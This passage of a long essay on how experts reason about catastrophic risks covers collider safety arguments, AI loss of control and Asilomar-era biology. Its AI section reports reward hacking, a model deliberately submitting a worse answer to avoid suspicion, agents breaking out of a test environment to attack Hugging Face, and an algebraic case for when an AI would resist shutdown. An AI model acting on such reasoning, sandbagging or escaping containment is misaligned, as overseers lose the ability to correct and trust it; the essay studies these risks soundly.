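After Kent's criticisms, the reviewers withdrew their reassuring descriptions. In the revised version, they gave bounds ten times tighter but declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. They also conceded that, on worst-case assumptions, observation alone could not provide a fully satisfactory limit. The case for safety now rested mainly on theory. Kent considered this an adequate scientific response but was troubled by how Brookhaven handled it. As Kent understood it, the US government had approved the experiments partly based on the first version, and in April 2003 the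 laboratory's website still directed readers to that version.

Kent's other main objection was that the bounds drawn from natural evidence depend on assumptions that could be wrong. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) played devil's advocate by looking for ways each bound could fail. The best lunar bound uses iron as a stand-in for gold, and fails if only the heaviest nuclei make strangelets. The supernova bound assumes that strangelets slower than a tenth of the speed of light survive collisions about as well as ordinary nuclei do. It also assumes that they last for millions of years, until a star forms. A strangelet that decayed after a second would be harmless in space but would have plenty of time to start a reaction on Earth.

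None of these possibilities is likely. Busza and colleagues thought the worst cases were contrived, and warned that piling them up doesn't make a dangerous strangelet more probable. But relying on a bound of one in 50 million requires at least that much confidence in the assumptions behind it, and neither group had shown that such confidence was justified.

Then there is the question of how small a risk has to be. Kent multiplied the supernova bound by the world's population:

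2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 billion people = 120 expected deaths

The weakest usable lunar bound, 10⁻⁵, gives 60,000 expected deaths. De Rújula called this kind of multiplication "absurd". The true risk may be zero, so it would be wrong to read 120 as a forecast. Kent replied that a bound can reassure people by itself only if they would go ahead even if the true risk were that high, and that nobody would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. This seems to answer the claim that the bounds alone were enough, but as Kent acknowledged, it does not weaken the theoretical case for safety.

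British rules for nuclear waste aim to keep the yearly risk of serious harm to a small group below one in a million. Kent argued that a consistent policy for a disaster that kills everyone would require a risk well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or below 10⁻²² if future generations count. Some people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed a much looser standard, under which an experiment is acceptable if it adds less risk than large asteroids pose, roughly 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent replied that an unavoidable natural risk doesn't normally justify imposing an avoidable one on other people.

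### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The next dispute concerned the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN launched in 2008 to collide protons at much higher energies. The legal scholar Johnson (2017) recounts in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* that the reason for thinking colliders could not produce a dangerous black hole changed several times. In 1999 the Brookhaven reviewers were confident that no foreseeable collider could come close to making a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that the LHC might make one if space has extra dimensions too small to notice, because gravity could then be far stronger at tiny distances than anyone has measured.

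A CERN safety report in 2003 relied on Hawking radiation, the process by which black holes are expected to lose energy and evaporate. Nobody has observed it, and a pioneer of the theory questioned it in 2004. In 2007 CERN set up a new safety group, which it never presented as independent, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009). One member, Michelangelo Mangano, worked with Steven Giddings of the University of California on the paper that became the basis of the group's report.

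In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) assumed for the sake of argument that Hawking radiation does not happen, then asked what else would have to be true for the Earth to be in danger.

Most black holes from the LHC would start with an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made the same charged black holes on the Earth and the Sun, and electrical forces would have stopped them there. The Earth and the Sun have survived for billions of years, so charged black holes can't be dangerous. Neutral black holes are harder to rule out as a danger because they would interact only through gravity and could pass through the Sun. A black hole could become neutral without evaporating only if one quantum process worked while a closely related one failed. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which this happens, but their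 safety argument didn't rely on that either.

They turned instead to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast neutral black hole. They compared how quickly such a black hole would grow in the Earth and in a star, cautiously assuming the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible in the star. These growth rates depend on the number of dimensions of space and time, which nobody knows, so they went through the possibilities.

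| Dimensions, including time | Minimum time to grow dangerous inside the Earth | What would have happened to dense stars |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (most extreme version) | About 300,000 years | White dwarfs would last only a few thousand years |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | White dwarfs would die about as fast |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | Heavy white dwarfs would die within about 80 million years of trapping a black hole |
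| 8 to 11 | About 100 billion years | Neutron stars would die within about 10 million years of trapping one |

Black holes that could consume the Earth before the Sun dies can't exist, because they would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know are more than a billion years old. The danger depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its unusual short-range form to the familiar one. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow too slowly to matter during the Sun's lifetime. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, the old white dwarfs should already be gone. These ranges overlap, so they cover every case.

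The calculation was possible even though nobody knows what happens inside a microscopic black hole. To grow large, the hole has to pull in matter from distances much greater than its own size, where physicists have tested the relevant laws thoroughly. So the calculation required very little knowledge of the hole itself, apart from how strongly it attracts matter.

The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga still argued that some danger remained, and Johnson writes that Giddings and Mangano answered only some of his points. Johnson was more concerned about who was doing the checking. By CERN's own count, half the world's particle physicists do research there, which makes a disinterested expert hard to find. John Ellis, who worked on the 2008 safety report, later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion" because, in his view, the same cosmic-ray argument could answer each new worry about accelerators.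 Johnson thought the changes of rationale could suggest that CERN had settled on its conclusion in advance. But the rationale would also have changed if each objection had led to a better argument. The 2008 paper supports this second reading, because it dropped the assumption critics had attacked and still found no danger.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

CERN stopped giving estimates of the probability of disaster, and so avoided the trouble that RHIC's numbers had caused. Its chief scientific officer told *The New Yorker* in 2007 that CERN officials had been told to say the probability was zero. Like Bethe's verdict on the atmosphere, this claim is true only if the reasoning behind it is sound.

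Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let X mean that the disaster happens and A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability if it is flawed. A safety report gives only P(X|A).

Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. Then

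P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is now about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The same correction would hardly matter for an ordinary risk, such as 10%.

One in a thousand is probably not too pessimistic an estimate of the chance that a safety argument has a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also counted about 30 steps in the supernova argument of Dar and colleagues. With a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. Four engineering reviews also missed a design error that caused an LHC magnet unit to explode during a test in 2007.

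In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the collider safety arguments. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The arguments' conclusion still held, since the corrected calculation put the risk below 10⁻¹² a year.

This case also shows the formula's weak point, which is that nobody knows the value of P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A flawed argument rules out disaster less firmly, but doesn't make it likely. Ord and colleagues accepted that this chance is very hard to estimate, but thought the burden of proof lay with anyone who assumed it was tiny. For the LHC, they supposed that the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, and that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths.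 Even then, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% for the risk to be acceptable. They concluded that the 2008 safety report should not be the final assessment of the LHC's safety.

Any safety argument might be flawed, but adding independent arguments can still make an experiment safe enough to accept. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the example above, a second such argument would reduce the part of the risk due to mistakes from one in a million to one in a billion. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for this approach, since their argument from dense stars matters only if black holes fail to evaporate and also lose their charge.

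How much this helps depends on whether the arguments are independent. Kent had noted that the theoretical and observational cases for RHIC's safety were not independent, because the observational bounds also relied on theories about strangelets. If those theories were wrong, both cases could fail. Arguments written by the same small group may also share blind spots, which is why Kent recommended having a separate team look for flaws, as did Ord and colleagues.

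### A precursor more powerful than the machine

Cosmic rays are an unusual precursor because the natural collisions are more energetic than the artificial ones. Giddings and Mangano estimated that the Earth has experienced up to 10²² collisions above the LHC's energy, compared with about 10¹⁷ planned for the machine. Physicists therefore didn't have to extrapolate from a weaker system to a stronger one. They only had to show that natural collisions would have left a dangerous product somewhere it could do visible damage, and most of the disputes were about this step.

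Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) later used RHIC's measurements in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* to argue that the LHC was very unlikely to make strangelets. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) repeated the black-hole analysis in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* for a proposed collider about seven times as powerful as the LHC.

The collider case rates "present" for a specified threat mechanism, since physicists wrote out each causal chain and examined every step. It also rates "present" for study on precursors, although physicists needed several attempts to find natural collisions that matched the ones in the machine. The governing laws rate only "partial", but evidence from nature made up for much of what theory couldn't settle. There was no adversary, since strangelets and black holes don't adapt to safety reviews. A small community did control the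 work, because each experiment needed one enormous machine, and a single laboratory could decide not to switch it on and also chose who would judge its safety.

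## How precisely can the danger from advanced AI be stated?

Physicists split the strangelet danger into four conditions, so critics could test each one separately. The argument that people might lose control of advanced AI can also be split into steps, but very few of those steps include numbers.

Paul Christiano gave a prominent version of the warning in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, printed in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them, even the American president, would be as powerless as one person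 fighting the US military.

The usual argument for expecting such an outcome has five steps.

| Step | Status in late 2026 | What researchers would need to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards measured success | Observed | How often a high score goes to work that nobody wanted |
| The system learns aims that differ from the intended ones | Partly observed | How strongly those aims govern its behaviour, and in how many situations |
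| Many such aims make it useful to gain resources and avoid shutdown | Derived from assumptions | The chance of a shutdown, and the chance that resisting it would fail |
| The system is capable enough to succeed | Conjectured | Its abilities compared with those of everyone who would oppose it |
| Nobody stops it | Conjectured | The chance that people notice and react in time |

### What training rewards, and what models learn from it

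*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that training scores are only a proxy for what developers want, because they reduce everything people value to something as simple as a single number or a pass mark. Reward hacking occurs when a model exploits the gap between the two. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in mathematical reasoning by allowing only the kinds of change to the network that occur in training runs without reward hacking, and this delayed the behavior.

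The latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat less often than earlier ones. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a test by the security startup Gray Swan across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, and models from several other companies cheated at least 10% of the time. Even at a rate of 0.8%, an AI agent with a thousand chances to cheat would do so about eight times.

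A low rate of cheating doesn't show what a model is aiming for. A model that aims to do what its developers intend and one that aims for a high score behave identically whenever the intended behaviour earns the high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They further trained saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from partway through its training, on invented documents. Some copies were trained on documents in which the grader, the program that scores the model's work, rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. For the other copies, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave the copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor.

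Late in o3's training, the model broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if they said it rewarded honesty. Earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. So the effect of what the model had learned about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

These copies had no safety training, so the results don't show how OpenAI's released models behave, and the trend was weaker in some of the other tests. But safety training may not solve the problem, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards gets the same score as a model with the intended aim. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case in which one of Anthropic's Mythos models obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

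All of this evidence is about single tasks. The argument also depends on the system having aims that last beyond one task and affect how it treats the rest of the world. MIRI's *The Problem* supports this step with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured only the spread of genes, but people ended up with a taste for sugar and fat, which now leads them to junk food. The analogy shows that a simple target can produce quite different aims, but not that training a neural network produces aims as lasting as human appetites.

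### Why very different aims could lead to the same conflict

The danger might not depend much on which unintended aim a system had. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different final goals would give a capable system the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) traces the idea to work that Steve Omohundro, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom published between 2008 and 2014.

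An AI wouldn't need to fear death to resist being shut down, because a shutdown would be an obstacle to completing its task. MIRI points to Stockfish, a chess program that changes its plans whenever an opponent gets in the way, without needing human-like feelings about winning.

A little algebra shows the reasoning. Suppose a system would complete its task with probability *p* if it kept running, and that people have a chance *s* of shutting it down first. Suppose it could instead try to prevent a shutdown, with a chance *f* that the attempt fails and ends the task. Then

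chance of success if it leaves the switch alone = *p* × (1 − *s*)

chance of success if it resists = *p* × (1 − *f*)

Resisting is better whenever *f* is smaller than *s*. Since *p* cancels out, the same comparison applies whether the task is to prove theorems or to make money. If the chance of a shutdown is 10%, a system does better to resist if its attempt would fail only 1% of the time, but to leave the switch alone if it would fail half the time. So a weak system and a strong one could behave differently even if they had the same aim.

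The conclusion follows only if the system chooses actions for their effect on the task and attaches no value to obeying people. (There are also formal theorems on power-seeking, which have their own assumptions.) Cohen (2026), in *The loss of control of AI*, applies similar reasoning to reward. An agent that maximises its long-term reward has an incentive to take complete control of that reward, which means blocking human control, if it can be confident of succeeding. Possible remedies include having the agent imitate people or consider only the near future, but these seem to make it less capable.

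In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) disputes some sceptics' claim that companies won't build systems with aims of their own. He argues that personal assistants, trading systems and military robots all work better when they can act independently, and that investors profit from this.

Christiano expects the conflict to develop gradually. He thinks that agents penalised for cheating may learn to hide it, and may then come to treat the rules and the people who enforce them as obstacles, according to Fakti's *Paul Christiano*. His main example is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* notes that many of the year's incidents involved models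 with their usual safeguards turned off.

The introduction to Christiano's lectures says the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover. The main differences were that the agents did not see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. The agents seem to have broken into other computers for the sake of one test, so the incident is much better evidence of reward hacking than of a lasting drive for power, although breaking in to get something useful does fit instrumental convergence.

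### Could such a system succeed?

Christiano argues that AI will soon be capable enough because it could take over the research that improves AI, with each improvement speeding up the next. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports some of his figures. A year ago, AI systems did acceptable work on fewer than 2% of a set of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours, and they now do so on about 40%. Within two months, he had raised his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds, though he had little confidence in the data.

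Christiano said in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) that if progress continues as it has since 2018, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything. On a podcast that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano estimated a one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. This estimate does not address whether the AI would try.

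An AI system that is better than any individual person could still lose to all people together. In the comments on *The bullseye framework*, an essay against AI doom, one reader argues that a single AI agent would have to be better than the vast majority of other agents, including other AIs, which the reader considers extremely unlikely because specialists have an advantage over generalists. This is a good objection to a lone system taking over, but it is weaker if many systems cooperate. Fakti reports that about 700 agents took part in the actions against Hugging Face and divided the work among themselves.

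Whether anyone would stop the AI depends on people as much as on the technology. Christiano doubts that current methods of assessing risk would reveal the problem in time. Nielsen thinks we can't realistically rely on turning the systems off, because society comes to depend on a widespread technology and powerful interests defend it, as with social media. He sees more hope in laws and institutions restraining AI as they restrain other powerful actors, but only if they can keep pace with it.

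### What the physicists could do that AI researchers can't

Each step in the argument about igniting the atmosphere involved a quantity, and where the physicists didn't know its value, they could assume the worst that theory allowed. But no established theory limits how well a future AI system could deceive its overseers or how quickly it could gain resources, so researchers who assumed the worst at every step would always conclude that disaster was certain. Even the simple comparison between *f* and *s* requires two numbers that nobody knows for a system that doesn't exist yet.

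Häggström notices a resemblance between the end of LA-602, the 1946 report on atmospheric ignition, and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources, and both reports called for further research. But the physicists knew they wanted the cross section of nitrogen measured, and they knew roughly what value would change their answer at the highest temperatures. OpenAI had no comparable quantity that could have settled the question.

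Loss of control therefore gets a "partial" rating for how well its threat mechanism is specified. Researchers can describe the whole chain of steps and test the early ones, but they still rely on judgement for the later ones.

### Why more detail is hard to supply

An AI investor once complained to Nielsen that people who fear AI never describe in convincing detail how things would go wrong. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Nielsen sympathises with the complaint but argues that it is inherently hard to answer. Critics can easily dismiss a vague scenario, but the most convincing way to show that AI could help someone destroy the world would be to publish a working method, which would create the danger the author wanted to prevent.

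Another objection to a detailed scenario is that if people can work out every step of a plan, carrying it out doesn't require superhuman intelligence, and they may be able to block it. In a 2025 essay, Nielsen imagines a cult that asks an AI to design a deadly virus. Sceptics can answer that developers will train the AI to refuse, that such a virus may be biologically impossible, or that governments will control the laboratory equipment. Nielsen has replies, but each one adds claims that a critic can question.

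He also points out that a very strong argument would probably change what people do. If someone had shown convincingly in about 1940 that nuclear weapons would ignite the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build them. When people heed such a warning and avoid the disaster, there is no disaster to confirm that the warning was right.

Nielsen recognises that these difficulties would exist even if the fears about AI were baseless. The difficulties help explain why the case is vague, but they don't make it stronger. They also affect some parts of the argument more than others. Publishing a recipe for a weapon would be dangerous, but researchers regularly publish experiments on reward hacking.

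In the 2025 essay, Nielsen compares today's debate about AI risk to climate science in the early twentieth century. Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about global warming because they believed different simple models, and satisfactory models only began to appear in the 1950s and 1960s. He thinks the debate about AI risk still relies on simple models. The risk may also be harder to predict than the climate, since a system much more intelligent than people could do something decisive that nobody had foreseen.

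### Probabilities without a calculation

Nobody can calculate the risk, so people estimate it. The chance of the whole chain is the chance of each step, given the steps before it, multiplied together. If the first step is certain and each of the other four has a 90% chance, the whole chain has a 66% chance. With 50% for each of the four, the chance is 6%, and with 20% it is 0.16%. People's estimates can therefore differ by a factor of hundreds even if nobody considers any of those four steps certain or impossible. These estimates also cover only this one route to disaster.

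Published estimates differ at least as widely. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively in the near future. In September 2026, according to Infobae, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, and called these figures personal judgements. In November he spoke of a "high risk", and of something like a coin flip if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He added that there was no quantitative model or set of similar events from which to get a number.

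The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this is a reason to keep such numbers out of public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they consider how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. For human extinction through AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or accidents that killed many people as the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps anyone estimate the chance of building superintelligent AI or losing control of it.

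A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. Scientists partly do this for asteroids. They can use the thousands of small impacts they have observed to work out how often large ones should happen, and they can estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. The danger from AI depends on future inventions and on how people govern them, and no comparable theory exists for either.

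Estimates of the danger rest on personal judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and people with a strong record in forecasting estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the forecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero. The participants tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

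A good record on other questions doesn't settle whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never gives a probability below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be fairly sure that the first would score better. Someone could overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand, and no realistic record would reveal it.

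Forecasters reply that anyone who takes a position on AI policy is already relying on an estimate. Calling the risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but people will interpret the word differently. If two people give numbers, they can see how far apart they are and discuss which events would change their minds. There are hardly any precedents for nuclear escalation either, but governments still have to judge how likely it is. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the combined estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% about two weeks before the invasion, while some commentators were still writing that it wouldn't happen.

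The Ukraine example shows that people can sometimes forecast an unusual event well. People knew within months whether that forecast was right, but nobody would survive to check a correct forecast of human extinction. The forecasters make a good case for expressing opinions as numbers, but the numbers are still opinions rather than measurements. The lack of a measurement doesn't mean that the risk is small.

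Nielsen objects to the idea of a "probability of doom" because the outcome depends on what people choose to do. Nitrogen would have behaved the same way whatever Oppenheimer decided, whereas a forecast about AI has to include what companies and governments will do. Christiano's coin flip partly avoids this problem, since it applies only if companies develop AI as fast as they can.

### The "Compton constant"

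Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants AI companies to calculate the risk anyway. In an interview for The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he urged them to work out the "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI would escape human control. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said. He argued that if several companies agreed on a figure, it would create the political will for global safety rules. He had calculated the probability himself at about 90%.

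*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models oversight as a contest between a strong AI system and the weaker ones that supervise it, and estimates the supervisors' chances of success from four simplified games. When the gap in ability was large, the supervisors' estimated failure rate was between 48% and 91%, depending on the game.

The supernova argument put a physical upper bound on the risk from RHIC, provided that its assumptions hold. Tegmark's 90% figure comes from a model and sets no such bound, so the true risk could be higher or lower. The figure would also change with the game and with the assumed gap in ability.

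In one of the games, an AI model plays a system trying to escape from a company, and another AI model decides whether it escaped. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that this differs greatly from a real escape, and say their model would need more realistic tests before it could estimate the real risk.

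## What did biologists do when they could not calculate the risk?

Molecular biologists in the 1970s could not calculate the risk of their experiments, just as AI researchers cannot calculate theirs today. They stopped the experiments that worried them most, resumed them under heavy precautions, and later tested whether the precautions had been necessary.

### From one experiment to a moratorium

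In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause cancer, to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The next step would have been to put the combined DNA into living *E. coli*. Another biologist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns, and Berg talked them over with colleagues and friends. They feared the altered bacteria might escape and spread, so he dropped the experiment.

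At a conference the next year, Herbert Boyer described a much easier method for joining DNA from any two organisms. According to Grace, the biologists there were both excited and worried. They voted to write to the president of the US National Academy of Sciences, which set up a committee chaired by Berg. In July 1974 the committee called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments. Some biologists disagreed, but everyone complied.

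Nobody could say how likely a disaster was. Unlike the bomb physicists, biologists had no theory that set an upper limit on the harm a foreign gene could do. They worried about gut bacteria that cause cancer, new plant diseases and drug-resistant microbes, but they could usually name the outcome more easily than explain how it would happen. Bernard Davis argued from natural selection that the new organisms would be at a disadvantage in the wild and so posed no risk to the public. Others tried to imagine what would happen if gut bacteria changed all over the world. Judging such arguments took knowledge of virology, bacteriology and epidemiology, which Grace thinks most participants probably lacked.

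The Asilomar conference ended the moratorium in February 1975. It recommended that most of the research resume under strict rules, but that biologists not experiment with highly pathogenic organisms or toxic genes. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had signed the call for a moratorium but soon changed his mind, and he voted against the organisers' final document, as did Stanley Cohen and Joshua Lederberg.

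### Matching containment to the hazard

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into rules in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. The rules required stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous.

Physical containment had four grades. P1 was an ordinary laboratory with good working habits. P2 added limits on who could enter, and P3 added safety cabinets and a flow of air into the room to keep microbes from drifting out. P4 laboratories had airlocks and sealed cabinets, and staff sterilised everything that left.

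Biological containment relied on the weakness of the bacteria. The lowest grade, EK1, used a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that lives poorly in the gut. EK2 required a strain so weakened that no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 also required tests in animals and other environments to confirm the weakness. The best-known EK2 strain, χ1776, couldn't build its cell wall without a chemical that the human body doesn't supply, and bile killed it.

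Neither kind of containment was enough alone. A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so if someone spilled that much of an EK2 strain, about ten cells might still carry the DNA. Stronger containment of one kind could partly make up for weaker containment of the other. For example, researchers could work with monkey or human DNA either in a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or in a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria.

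The hazard estimates behind the grades were guesses, though the grades looked exact. Regulators sensibly assumed, for instance, that DNA from species closer to humans was more likely to contain viruses that could infect people, but nobody had measured the difference.

### Testing the worst case

Berg had originally worried that a gut bacterium would deliver a cancer virus to the body. To test this without endangering anyone, an NIH group that included Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe used polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily and can cause tumours in rodents but is not known to harm people.

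As a baseline, they needed to know how well the viral DNA could infect a mouse without its protein shell. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus. Even so, injecting between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a microgram was typically enough to infect a mouse. Mice that ate micrograms of the DNA, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected. The test could therefore detect tiny amounts of injected viral DNA, and eating the DNA seemed far less dangerous than injecting it.

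For the main experiment, the group inserted the complete polyoma genome into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. They grew the plasmid in χ1776 bacteria inside a P4 laboratory, then fed the living bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. None of the mice caught polyoma.

One variation did cause infections. The researchers inserted two copies of the polyoma genome, joined end to end, into a virus that infects bacteria, then injected that virus into mice. A single copy is interrupted where it joins the bacterial virus's DNA, but a double copy contains one unbroken genome that a mouse cell can release. The result was still reassuring, because the infection required an injection and an unusual arrangement of DNA, and was much weaker than infection with ordinary polyoma.

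The viral genes were still harmful after growing in bacteria. In *Transformation of rat embryo fibroblasts by cloned polyoma virus DNA fragments*, polyoma DNA extracted from χ1776 efficiently converted rat cells into cells that grow like a tumour. So the mice were safe because the bacteria were very bad at getting the DNA into animal cells. Plant biologists had seen something similar. In *Cloning of cauliflower mosaic virus (CLMV) DNA in Escherichia coli*, Szeto, Hamer and colleagues (1977) found that a plant virus's DNA no longer infected test plants after being cloned in bacteria.

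These tests covered only a few viruses and hosts, and they could reveal little about a bacterium that made a toxin. But they directly addressed the danger that had first caused alarm. By 1979 biologists were cloning the DNA of cancer viruses fairly routinely. Hager, Chang and colleagues (1979) did so in "an approved EK2 host", as they describe in *Molecular cloning of the Harvey sarcoma virus closed circular DNA intermediates*.

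Biologists also learned that DNA often moves between species in nature, so recombinant organisms were less novel than they had seemed at Asilomar. The NIH began to relax its rules in 1978 and continued as evidence came in. Grace writes that by 2015 the rules placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

### Sound caution or false alarm?

Berg came to think that the scientists had overestimated the risks. But he said in 2007 that they had no data at the time, and that "it was sensible to choose the prudent approach". In a 2015 remark quoted by AI Impacts, he recalled that the committee's members privately thought the experiments carried little or no risk, "but … nobody could say zero risk".

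People who regard the episode as a false alarm can use the same remarks against him. The moratorium delayed promising research because of a danger that its sponsors thought unlikely, and Grace found little that it contributed to science. Almost no experiment could meet a standard of zero risk. Cohen and Boyer, whose methods had made the new research possible, both criticised the process.

The early experiments took place under the precautions, so their good safety record alone can't settle the argument. The polyoma tests and the decades of safe work under looser rules are better evidence that the danger was small. None of this evidence existed in 1974, when the critics had no more data than Berg did.

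The precautions also improved physical safety in laboratories, whether or not the feared organisms were real. Scientists from other fields were moving into molecular biology without established safety habits, and laboratories had done little about the hazards of natural viruses. Berg and the geneticist George Church consider better physical safety one of Asilomar's most important results.

Caution was probably the right choice given what biologists knew. The full moratorium lasted only about seven months, and the rules that replaced it let researchers collect the evidence for relaxing them. A halt with no way to gather such evidence would be much harder to defend.

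### What a mirror bacterium would be

Church was also one of 38 scientists who published a warning about mirror life in *Science* in December 2024. Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Natural organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. It couldn't evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and every molecule would have to be reversed at once. But someone might build one.

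In isolation, a mirror bacterium would behave just like its natural counterpart, as long as its food was also mirror-image or had no handedness. The danger would come from its contact with other life. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) describes how it might cause harm.

Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and a receptor that fits one shape may not fit its mirror image. In experiments, the body's enzymes have trouble cutting mirror proteins into the fragments that immune cells need to examine, and the proteins don't reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria regularly enter through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy animal's immune system clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed the host. They wouldn't need to be adapted to a particular host, so they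 might infect an unusually wide range of species.

Outside the body, the viruses that kill natural bacteria couldn't infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest them. Mirror bacteria might therefore spread like an invasive species with few predators.

The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that mirror bacteria would start at a metabolic disadvantage because they could use fewer nutrients. But *E. coli* can grow well on nutrients that have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues think many environments, including the insides of animals, contain enough of them. Engineers could also give mirror bacteria genes for consuming ordinary glucose.

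Adamala and colleagues gave no probability, but they wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They also wrote that most of them had begun as sceptics.

### How much of it exists

Chemists can already make mirror DNA thousands of units long and some large mirror proteins, including enzymes that copy mirror DNA. But nobody has made a mirror ribosome, the machine a cell uses to build proteins, or assembled even a natural bacterium entirely from non-living parts. If biologists learned to assemble one, and chemists could make mirror versions of the parts, the same method should produce a mirror bacterium.

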